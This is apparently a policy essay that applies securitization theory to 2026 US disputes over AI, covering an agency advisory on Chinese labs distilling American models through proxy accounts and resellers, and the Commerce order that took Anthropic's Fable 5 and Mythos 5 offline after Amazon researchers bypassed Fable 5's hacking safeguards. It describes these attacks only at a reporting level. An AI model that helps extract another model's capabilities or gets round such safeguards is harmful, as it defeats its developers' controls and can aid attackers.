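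The labs' language became harsher in February 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of "industrial-scale campaigns" to "illicitly extract" Claude's capabilities. Anthropic's post still mentioned its terms of service, but its title called the campaigns "attacks".

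The word "attack" alone proves little, because security researchers had written about "model extraction attacks" for about a decade without implying anything about war. In its post, Anthropic went further, linking distillation to foreign military and surveillance systems and warning that "the window to act is narrow". That warning resembles the point of no return in the Copenhagen School's grammar of security. Anthropic also used the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. It competes with the companies it accused, so it stood to gain from both the accusation and the controls, though that doesn't make the accusation false.

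On 23 April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios took up the language in a memorandum to the heads of federal departments, writing of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. The administration promised to share intelligence with American labs and explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable, according to The Next Web. The passage of the memorandum that Lawfare quotes describes proxy accounts and "jailbreaking", or using prompts to get a model to ignore its restrictions, but Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreigners as "cracking into" American networks. The State Department then sent a cable asking diplomats to raise concerns about "adversaries' extraction and distillation" of American models, TechRadar reported.

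### The advisory of 8 September

In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate technique but accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" use of it. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They said the companies had hidden their origin behind "transfer stations", grey-market services that resell access, and had switched routes automatically when a lab blocked one.

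In its earlier post, Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, based on internet addresses, payment patterns and details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which produces scores for training a student model by trial and error. The evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders can't inspect the underlying records.

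Parts of the advisory are weaker. Its list of models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek kept updating V3 that year, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but the dates are wrong as written. The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had already stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research.

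The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction. The Reuters investigation found Chinese government documents that encourage distillation, but none that instruct companies to distil American models.

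### China's reply

China's Commerce Ministry answered the next day that the allegations had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation "a normal technical and commercial matter" and accused Washington of "tying the interests of certain companies and capital to national security" (Sinocism's translation, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). The accusation resembles a securitization theorist's criticism, although the ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

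Its denial is hard to accept in full. In a 2025 paper, Alibaba's own researchers described using OpenAI's models to generate training material. Such papers show that Chinese companies have trained on American models' answers, though they do not prove that anyone ran thousands of fake accounts. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* describes an earlier statement, from July, that rejected the accusation while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries.

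The ministry also accused the United States of double standards, because American companies distil Chinese models. They do, but DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows it, whereas Anthropic doesn't even sell Claude in China. The comparison is a better argument that distillation is ordinary than a defence of breaking a contract.

### How much distillation explains

The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development, and a US official told Reuters that the government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

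The published counts are not enough to show how much American models' answers affected DeepSeek's models. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude averaged 1,000 tokens each, they came to about 150 million tokens, or roughly 0.001 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek first trained V3. But developers use distilled answers late in training, when a few thousand good examples can change a model's behaviour considerably. Anthropic also counted only the traffic it had noticed on Claude. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American answers.

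If Chinese progress depends mainly on distillation, limits on chip sales may be working better than they seem, as Anthropic argues. If it depends mainly on engineering, stopping distillation would slow Chinese labs much less than officials hope.

### The five signs

The advisory describes a threat to the country's technological lead, not to its survival. The agencies wrote of a threat to "U.S. technological leadership", and CISA's acting director warned of campaigns that "threaten to close the gap", according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. The advisory does name an enemy, since it puts China in the title and lists six companies, but most of its advice concerns suspicious conduct.

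The advisory only makes recommendations, so it suspends no rules. It also sets no date for reviewing the accusations, though that would matter more if they had legal consequences. On these signs, the advisory falls short of even a full securitizing move and is better described as a commercial dispute expressed in the language of national security.

The remaining sign, a closed decision, is partly present. The agencies advised labs to degrade their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, for example by reducing the depth of reasoning. This secrecy is sensible because a distiller who knew would switch accounts. But eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) cautions that heavy business use can produce some of the same signals. An honest customer could therefore pay full price for worse answers without knowing there was a decision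 to appeal. A lab could reduce the harm by having a person review each case and refunding customers it had wrongly suspected.

The Paris School would also notice that the agencies classified the activity under MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems with headings such as "privilege escalation" and "exfiltration". An analyst who works from such a catalogue may come to see customers who use a model heavily as intruders.

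### What each remedy would stop

Labs can already do a good deal under their contracts, but some officials and legislators want stronger measures. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee advanced in April 2026, would require assessments of extraction campaigns, create a public list of those responsible and authorize sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The government could also use the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign parties that exporters may not supply without a licence.

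| Remedy | What it would stop | What would get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Bulk copying through a few accounts | Copying spread over thousands of accounts |
| Identity and payment checks | Many fake accounts | Resellers and shared accounts |
| Detection, with labs sharing what they find | Coordinated campaigns, sometimes while they run | Small or well-disguised campaigns |
| Altered answers | Some of the benefit of copying | Distillers who test the quality of answers |
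| Contract suits | Resellers and companies with assets within a court's reach | Companies with neither assets nor customers abroad |
| Sanctions | Much of a company's business with American firms and banks | Companies that sell mainly in China |
| Entity listing | Legal purchases of American chips and technology | Queries through a reseller |
| Access bans | Purchases under a company's own name | Purchases under a false one |

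Labs need several of the routine measures at once, as rate limits show. Anthropic counted about 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. A busy programmer could easily exceed that, so a limit low enough to stop the average fake account would also stop legitimate customers. Detection works better because it can connect accounts that send similar prompts or share a payment method. But distillers spread their requests over several labs and cloud companies, so each company sees only part of a campaign. SecureWorld points out that the agencies called for these competitors to share information but didn't specify who would organize the sharing or what legal protection the companies would have.

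Sanctions could deter a company such as Alibaba, which has a large business abroad, from distilling. They would not recover answers already copied, and they could provoke the countermeasures China has threatened. A sanctions law passed by Congress need not be an extraordinary measure if the companies it lists can see enough of the evidence to contest it.

An Entity List designation restricts what a company can buy, which may slow its training but doesn't stop it from querying models. The Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.AI, on the list in January 2025. According to the agencies, Z.AI had nonetheless distilled billions of tokens from newer American models by mid-2026. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends further policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips, which are needed to train a student model and to run large distillation campaigns.

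Access bans have a similar weakness. Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but the campaigns it described happened anyway. A government ban could add penalties for resellers, but someone would still have to find out who was behind each account.

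## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026, the US government tried a much broader access ban, aimed at an American lab's customers. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from accessing its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

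Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier, on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which the company describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work.

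Anthropic and the government were already fighting in court. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk", after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The label allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and bar Anthropic's products from defence work. Judges later disagreed about the label, because the Pentagon had relied on two different rules to impose it. In August a federal judge in California found that the government had acted illegally out of "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*). A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other rule by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

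### A voluntary system, ten days old

On 2 June President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He told the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it. A lab can ask whether a model it is developing is covered. The lab can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners.

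All of this is voluntary for labs. One clause states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) credits the voluntary approach to David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, who thought licensing would let the biggest labs capture their regulator.

Agencies had until 1 August to produce the test, the threshold and the voluntary procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic released its models seven weeks before that deadline. But several people told reporters that officials had warned the company its release would be the executive order's first test case, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

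The licensing clause applies only to its own section, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Eighteen days

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" the company needed a licence to export either model to any country or release it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. An engineer on a work visa counts as a foreign person, so the requirement covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

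Anthropic disabled both models that night and left its others running. An administration official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. The company and officials continued to hold daily talks.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies. He exempted those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own but did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He wrote that suitable safeguards were in place and that his department had evaluated the models' "diversion risks" (quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

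Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

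Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's side of the agreement. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique behind the dispute. By the company's own figures, the classifier blocks that technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and a share of its computing power for joint research.

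### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The dispute began when Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Both sides accept that the researchers bypassed some safeguard, but disagree about what this gave them access to.

Sacks said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable, and that before the government resorted to export law, it had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports Sacks's account alongside Anthropic's. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had used Fable 5 to access the more powerful model's full hacking abilities.

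Anthropic described something much smaller in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued on the night of the order. It said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. By 30 June the company had acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It added that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

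Anthropic's version is easier to check, since anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests. But the company had a great deal of money at stake and ran the tests itself. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested its old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. Public confirmation from CAISI would be awkward for the government, but this account of its findings comes from Anthropic. Officials gave their side mostly through anonymous remarks to reporters.

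The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. A senior official called the company reckless and said it had claimed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat. The source said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

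Concern about China may also have motivated the order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but the report came from a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* also treats the China connection as unconfirmed. Semafor reported a different concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too close to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

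Hoefer also explains why agreement on the facts might not have ended the dispute. A government can restrict a model because it lets attackers do something they could not do before, or because it has a dangerous ability, even if other available models have it too. Anthropic's defence works only under the first approach. The second is easier to administer, because officials need not know what every other model can do, but it could cover nearly every frontier model. CAISI already tests models before their release, but Hoefer complains that nobody has published a standard connecting test results to restrictions.

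### How a letter can stop an export

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of software and "technology" as well as physical goods. "Technology" roughly means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The deemed-export rule extends these controls to sharing such information with foreign nationals inside the United States. If a company in San Francisco shows a French engineer the secret plans of a controlled machine, the law treats the company as having sent the plans to France.

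BIS can write a general rule and invite public comment, or it can act faster by sending one company a confidential "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for certain transactions. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. A public rule often follows. The article describes the tool as familiar but the breadth of its use against Anthropic as unprecedented.

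Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give this fear some basis, but it knows of no precedent for using these provisions to require a licence for every foreigner in every country. The order also cut off Fable 5 users in countries that the second provision does not list, such as Canada.

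In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as the same statute requires before officials identify an emerging technology to control. They also asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested competing models against the same standard, and who could decide to restore access.

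### Why using a model may not be an export

The main legal question about the order is whether Anthropic exports anything when a customer uses Fable 5. The customer sends prompts and gets answers, but never receives the model's weights or source code.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that letting someone use cloud software from abroad is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable, though legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

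Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also compares the model with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Giving a foreigner in the United States controlled source code is a deemed export, but giving the same person object code is not, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it. By the same reasoning, a model's answer isn't a release of the model just because distillation is possible.

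The department's best argument is that some of the model's answers might be exports. Rozenshtein notes that "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. A working attack that Fable 5 wrote for a customer in another country might therefore qualify. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's filters could not stop dangerous answers, so the legal dispute depends on the unresolved dispute over the jailbreak.

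No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped its case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

Some export lawyers see nothing irregular in the order. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, calls the government's case persuasive and describes the order, on that reading, as "the system working as designed". Export law has long covered software and intangible technology, and officials who fear a leak are supposed to stop it first and argue about the technical details later. Hoefer gives the strongest reason for this view, that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread.

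This reasoning fits a shipment of chips better than a running model. A chip can't be recalled once it has left the port, but Anthropic could change Fable 5 or switch it off at any time. The only risk in waiting a few days for a hearing would have been what attackers extracted in the meantime. That could have been a lot if Sacks was right about the jailbreak, or almost nothing if Anthropic was right. Loveless also accepts that export law has barely begun to settle how serious a model's flaw must be, who decides, and how the company can respond.

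### The order against the five signs

The 12 June letter had legal force, unlike the agencies' later advisory on distillation. It shows more of the five signs of securitization than the advisory does, but several only in part.

The survival claim is weak. Lutnick invoked national security, which covers far more than survival, and Sacks spoke of a cyber weapon without mentioning the country's existence. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, came closer on 30 June, when he compared the abilities of the most advanced models to those of nuclear weapons, but his colleagues lifted the controls that same day.

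Lutnick excluded people by nationality rather than targeting a harmful act such as writing exploits. On its face, that meets one sign of securitization, a named enemy. But the excluded group is an odd fit for an enemy because it includes British hospitals, Canadian lawyers and most of the world's people. The only hostile states involved were those in the regulation he cited.

It is much harder to say whether he suspended a rule. The order rested on a statute, and Congress had deliberately given BIS a way to act without the usual rulemaking. But the department did not follow its own published opinions on remote access, and it may have skipped a notice procedure. A court ruling that using a model is not an export would have meant that the government had imposed a licensing system without authority, ten days after the president disclaimed one. No court reached the question, so the order meets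 this sign at most in part. Because this sign carries the most weight of the five, the order is not a clear case of securitization.

The decision process was closed at first. Lutnick gave Anthropic no written reasons for the order, the company said it had received only verbal evidence, and its customers had no say. The process became somewhat more open afterwards. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, members of Congress asked questions, a customer went to court, and Anthropic criticized the order publicly while it negotiated. Outsiders still could not see the criteria the department used to restore access.

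The ban applied "until further notice", with no end date. The letter described how to apply for a licence but not when the ban would be reviewed. In practice, the government reviewed it daily and withdrew it after 18 days, but Lutnick kept the option of bringing it back. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic faces this possibility as it prepares to sell shares to the public.

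### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

RUSI, the British think tank, treats the order and Trump's executive order as the securitization of access to frontier AI. It objects that a few people increasingly decide who may use these models, in the name of national security and on terms outsiders can't see, though it does not deny that the models deserve security attention. Some of its evidence is thin. For example, it cites the British government's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute, which changed the wording but suspended nothing. Its account of three consequences is more useful.

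One problem is fragmented access. OpenAI and Anthropic already had their own tiers of access for security researchers, and the government then added a tier of "trusted partners". RUSI argues that such labels are political designations used in place of technical ones. A company missing from Lutnick's list on 26 June had no published criteria to check itself against and nobody to appeal to.

The order also excluded America's allies, who lost the models along with everyone else. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch", according to Sobhan. RUSI expects more governments to build their own models or adopt open Chinese ones, as Singapore's national programme has done with Alibaba's Qwen. Several of these plans were already under way, and the outage of less than three weeks did not cause them, but it gave their supporters a good example to cite.

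RUSI considers capture the most serious danger. Without a common standard, each lab negotiates with the government alone, and a company that officials have just labelled a supply chain risk is in a poor position to refuse them anything. Labs also have an incentive to cooperate, since being known as a trusted partner may win them government contracts. Events in June fit this account fairly well. On the day Lutnick partly lifted the ban, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners because the government had asked it to, though it had received no order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

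### Banned users and stolen weights

Lutnick's order restricted who could use a running model but did not make the model's weights harder to steal. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights stay on American servers and only the use of their capabilities crosses borders. A thief would take the weights themselves. Someone who had copied them before 12 June could have kept running the model throughout the ban, without any of the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had to work around.

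Lutnick barred Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have had access to the weights, from both models. He did not require the company to encrypt anything, reduce the number of people who could copy the weights, or slow the flow of data out of its servers, so the defences against an outside hacker or a dishonest American employee stayed the same. The ban may even have slowed the repairs, since it could lock out researchers the company needed to fix the problem, as Rozenshtein warned. Two weeks later, the department exempted the foreign employees for Mythos 5. The conditions Sobhan lists for lifting the controls concern general security risks, cooperation and malicious activity, and include no specific standard for guarding weights.

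A national security memorandum of 5 June addressed the problem of theft more directly but attracted far less attention. In it, Trump told defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI technology. The Congressional Research Service says this could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support, none of which requires a ban on foreigners. It also sees a danger in the executive order's arrangements, because federal systems would gather sensitive details about many companies' models in one place and become a target.

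### The power Amodei had asked for

Anthropic did not object to governments having the power to block a model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such a power days before the letter arrived. *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for rules modelled on those for aircraft. Outside experts would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. If the tests showed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei wanted the law to limit this power to those four dangers and to protect companies against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

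The June order concerned one of his four dangers, and a regulator with the powers he described might also have withdrawn Fable 5. But it would have had to rely on an outside assessment, and the law would have set limits on the decision in advance. Lutnick acted under provisions written for other purposes, based on a report that Anthropic said the government had not given it. In its statement that night, the company repeated that it supported a power to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

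Sacks's charge that licensing leads to regulatory capture could also be made against Amodei's proposal. A company worth nearly a trillion dollars can pay for outside tests more easily than a new competitor can, and it has the staff to help write the standards. A threshold based on computing power would exempt most small companies, but not a well-funded newcomer. Amodei also treated protecting model weights as a separate duty. He wanted developers of advanced models to meet strong security standards, hire people to attack their systems, and work with the government against the most capable thieves, even if no one had found a reason to withhold the model from the public.

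## What desecuritization would look like

Desecuritization, the return to ordinary political and legal bargaining, takes more than the end of one ban. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the June 2026 controls, Anthropic could offer Fable 5 again, but he could still stop it with another letter. Nobody had settled what evidence he would need or how the company could contest his decision.

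### Ways back to normal politics

Bourbeau and Vuori's *Security, Resilience, and Desecuritization* lists three options that Wæver set out in 2000. People can avoid talking about an issue in security terms. If it has already become a security issue, they can respond in ways that don't alarm the other side and start a spiral of escalation, or they can move it back into normal politics. A lab takes the first option when it justifies two-person approval by saying that it can't recall a copied file. A government takes the second when it hardens its own data centres without sabotaging a rival's. A legislature takes the third when it replaces orders like Lutnick's with a law that companies can challenge.

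In *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011), Lene Hansen reviewed the research on desecuritization and found four forms. The oldest is change through stabilization, in which people stop treating an issue as a security matter while the larger conflict continues. Her example is Cold War détente. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, wanted to use the kind of reassurance Wæver described to stabilize the status quo in order to overcome it. This required Western governments to accept repressive regimes as legitimate partners. The United States and China could do something similar by agreeing on how to handle AI incidents while remaining rivals.

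In replacement, a new threat takes the old one's place. For instance, Turkey's relations with Syria and Iran stopped being a security matter while northern Iraq was becoming one. Some theorists, following the German jurist Carl Schmitt, think this is unavoidable because a political community needs an enemy to define itself. The Copenhagen School does not accept that all politics works this way, but the pattern is common enough to watch for. A lab that stopped suspecting its Chinese engineers and began suspecting its Saudi ones would still be treating a group of its own staff as a threat.

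Rearticulation goes further, because the parties resolve the grievance behind the threat. Danes and Germans fought two wars over their border region between 1848 and 1864. A referendum settled the border in 1920, and Germany accepted the result partly because it had just lost the First World War. Both countries adopted policies for the minorities on either side, and today hardly anyone treats the border as a political issue. Labs have no comparable grievance to settle with thieves, so the threat of theft is unlikely to end this way while model weights are worth stealing.

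The last form, silencing, is the most troubling. After Sierra Leone's civil war, aid programmes treated men who had fought as a danger to the peace and paid for their return to civilian life. Megan MacKenzie found that the same programmes described women who had fought as victims or camp followers, so the women missed out on the money. The women were no longer treated as a security issue, but nobody was debating their situation either. A lab that quietly hired fewer Chinese engineers would be silencing them in a similar way.

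Theorists disagree about whether anyone can desecuritize an issue on purpose. A minister who announces that something is no longer a threat invites people to argue about whether it is one, which keeps people discussing it in the language of security. Andreas Behnke concluded that issues can only fade away. Bourbeau and Vuori reply that politicians do make deliberate moves away from security, and can do so before a securitization has succeeded. That possibility matters for AI labs because officials have only partly securitized them, so most desecuritization would be preventive.

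In *Security and the democratic scene* (2004), Claudia Aradau objected that the Copenhagen School treated desecuritization as a matter for analysis when it was primarily a choice between a politics of universal norms and slow procedures and one that relies on speed and excludes enemies. She proposed a concept of emancipation based on universality and recognition, which she kept separate from both security and desecuritization. Her argument sets a higher standard than removing an issue from the security agenda, and the silencing of the women in Sierra Leone would plainly fail to meet it.

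*Is securitization a 'negative' concept?* (Roe, 2012) replied that Aradau had assumed too much about what security must involve. If securitization does not always mean rushed decisions and enemies, it is not always bad. Roe's earlier article, *Securitization and minority rights*, argued that desecuritization may even be "logically impossible" in some cases. A national minority exists only as a distinct group, so it can't stop defending its identity without disappearing. Dandrifosse's summary of that article, also titled *Securitization and Minority Rights*, explains Roe's alternative, which is to manage such cases through democratic rules that protect the minority and integrate it into the state. Labs are in a somewhat similar position. They can't stop guarding their weights, but ordinary rules can govern how they do it.

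### How encryption stopped being a weapon

The United States has already moved encryption most of the way from emergency treatment to ordinary regulation. In 1990, US export rules classed most encryption software as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles. Anyone selling it abroad needed a licence from the State Department, which consulted the NSA, whose job included reading foreign messages. The law also barred courts from reviewing the decision to put an item on the list.

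From 1992, US companies could get quick approval to export mass-market software with 40-bit encryption keys. Such a key has 2<sup>40</sup> possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Foreign customers therefore got much weaker protection than Americans could, and many software makers sold the weak version to everyone because one product was easier to maintain.

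The rules also had odd results. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had illegally exported a weapon, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could legally post to Europe and scan. The State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could export a cryptography textbook but not a disk containing the code printed in it.

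In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise. The chip would encrypt telephone calls with a strong, secret algorithm that the NSA had designed. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to the calls. Companies did not have to use the chip, but the government planned to buy it and allow its export. Civil liberties groups opposed it, and technology companies doubted that foreigners would buy telephones if the U.S. government held the keys.

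In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the strong encryption in the government's Clipper chip without giving the government access. Each chip sent a block of data that let investigators identify its key, and the receiving chip checked that block with a code of only 16 bits. A caller could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts, or roughly 42 minutes. Few people bought Clipper telephones, and the scheme failed.

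In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code was speech protected by the Constitution. She later ruled that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained that speech, partly because they set no firm deadline for a decision and gave applicants no prompt way to have a court review a refusal. An appeals panel agreed with her in May 1999 by two votes to one, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before a final ruling. Other judges disagreed with Patel, and Karn lost in the trial court.

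President Clinton had moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department in November 1996. This was less of a return to normal politics than it looked. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products only if they promised to build in a way for the government to recover keys. Clinton's order also declared that exports could harm national security even if foreigners already sold equivalent products, and that courts could not review the evidence for this without exposing secrets. Congress had let the main export control statute lapse in 1994, so the department's rules rested on emergency powers under a declared national emergency.

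Commercial pressure also did much to loosen the controls on encryption. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption, and foreign firms were willing to supply it. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. A year earlier, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had shown that a machine costing less than $250,000 could find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. More than half of the members of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

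In January 2000 the government gave way and let companies export retail encryption with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. People could also publish encryption source code online if they notified the government. Exporters still had to report certain sales, and sales to some foreign governments still needed a licence. Exports to embargoed countries remained banned, and military encryption stayed on the munitions list. Police could still seek warrants, and the administration asked Congress for $80 million to help the FBI deal with encrypted evidence.

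These causes are hard to separate. The availability of encryption abroad probably mattered most, because it meant the controls cost American companies sales without keeping encryption from anyone determined to get it. The lawsuits added the risk that a court would strike down the whole system. Public expertise also helped. In 1996 a National Research Council committee, 13 of whose 16 members had received secret briefings, concluded that people could debate encryption policy reasonably without classified information. That undercut the claim that outsiders would agree with the NSA if they knew what it knew.

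The government desecuritized its export policy on encryption when it changed the law, but the NSA continued to work against commercial encryption. In 2013, newspapers reported from documents leaked by Edward Snowden that the agency had secretly worked to weaken it.

The case is a better guide to access bans than to the protection of weights. Labs lose money when officials ban foreign customers, just as software companies did, and capable foreign models weaken the argument for a ban. Labs do not have the same commercial incentive to reach SL4, since a lab that spends more than its competitors on security may fall behind them. A thief also can't get the weights of an unreleased frontier model from a foreign seller. But Patel's complaints about the lack of deadlines and court review apply to any system that lets officials stop a company from doing business.

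### A regime for labs

A desecuritized regime could still require labs to have better security than any of them has today. Most of its parts already exist, often in other industries.

| Element | Signs it removes | Does it exist now? |
|---|---|---|
| Published standard stated by attacker capability | Named enemy | Voluntary for labs; binding for US nuclear plants |
| Independent audit | Closed decision | Required of large EU financial firms; of labs only in some cases |
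| Incident reporting | Closed decision, in part | Yes in the EU; narrower in California; New York from January 2027 |
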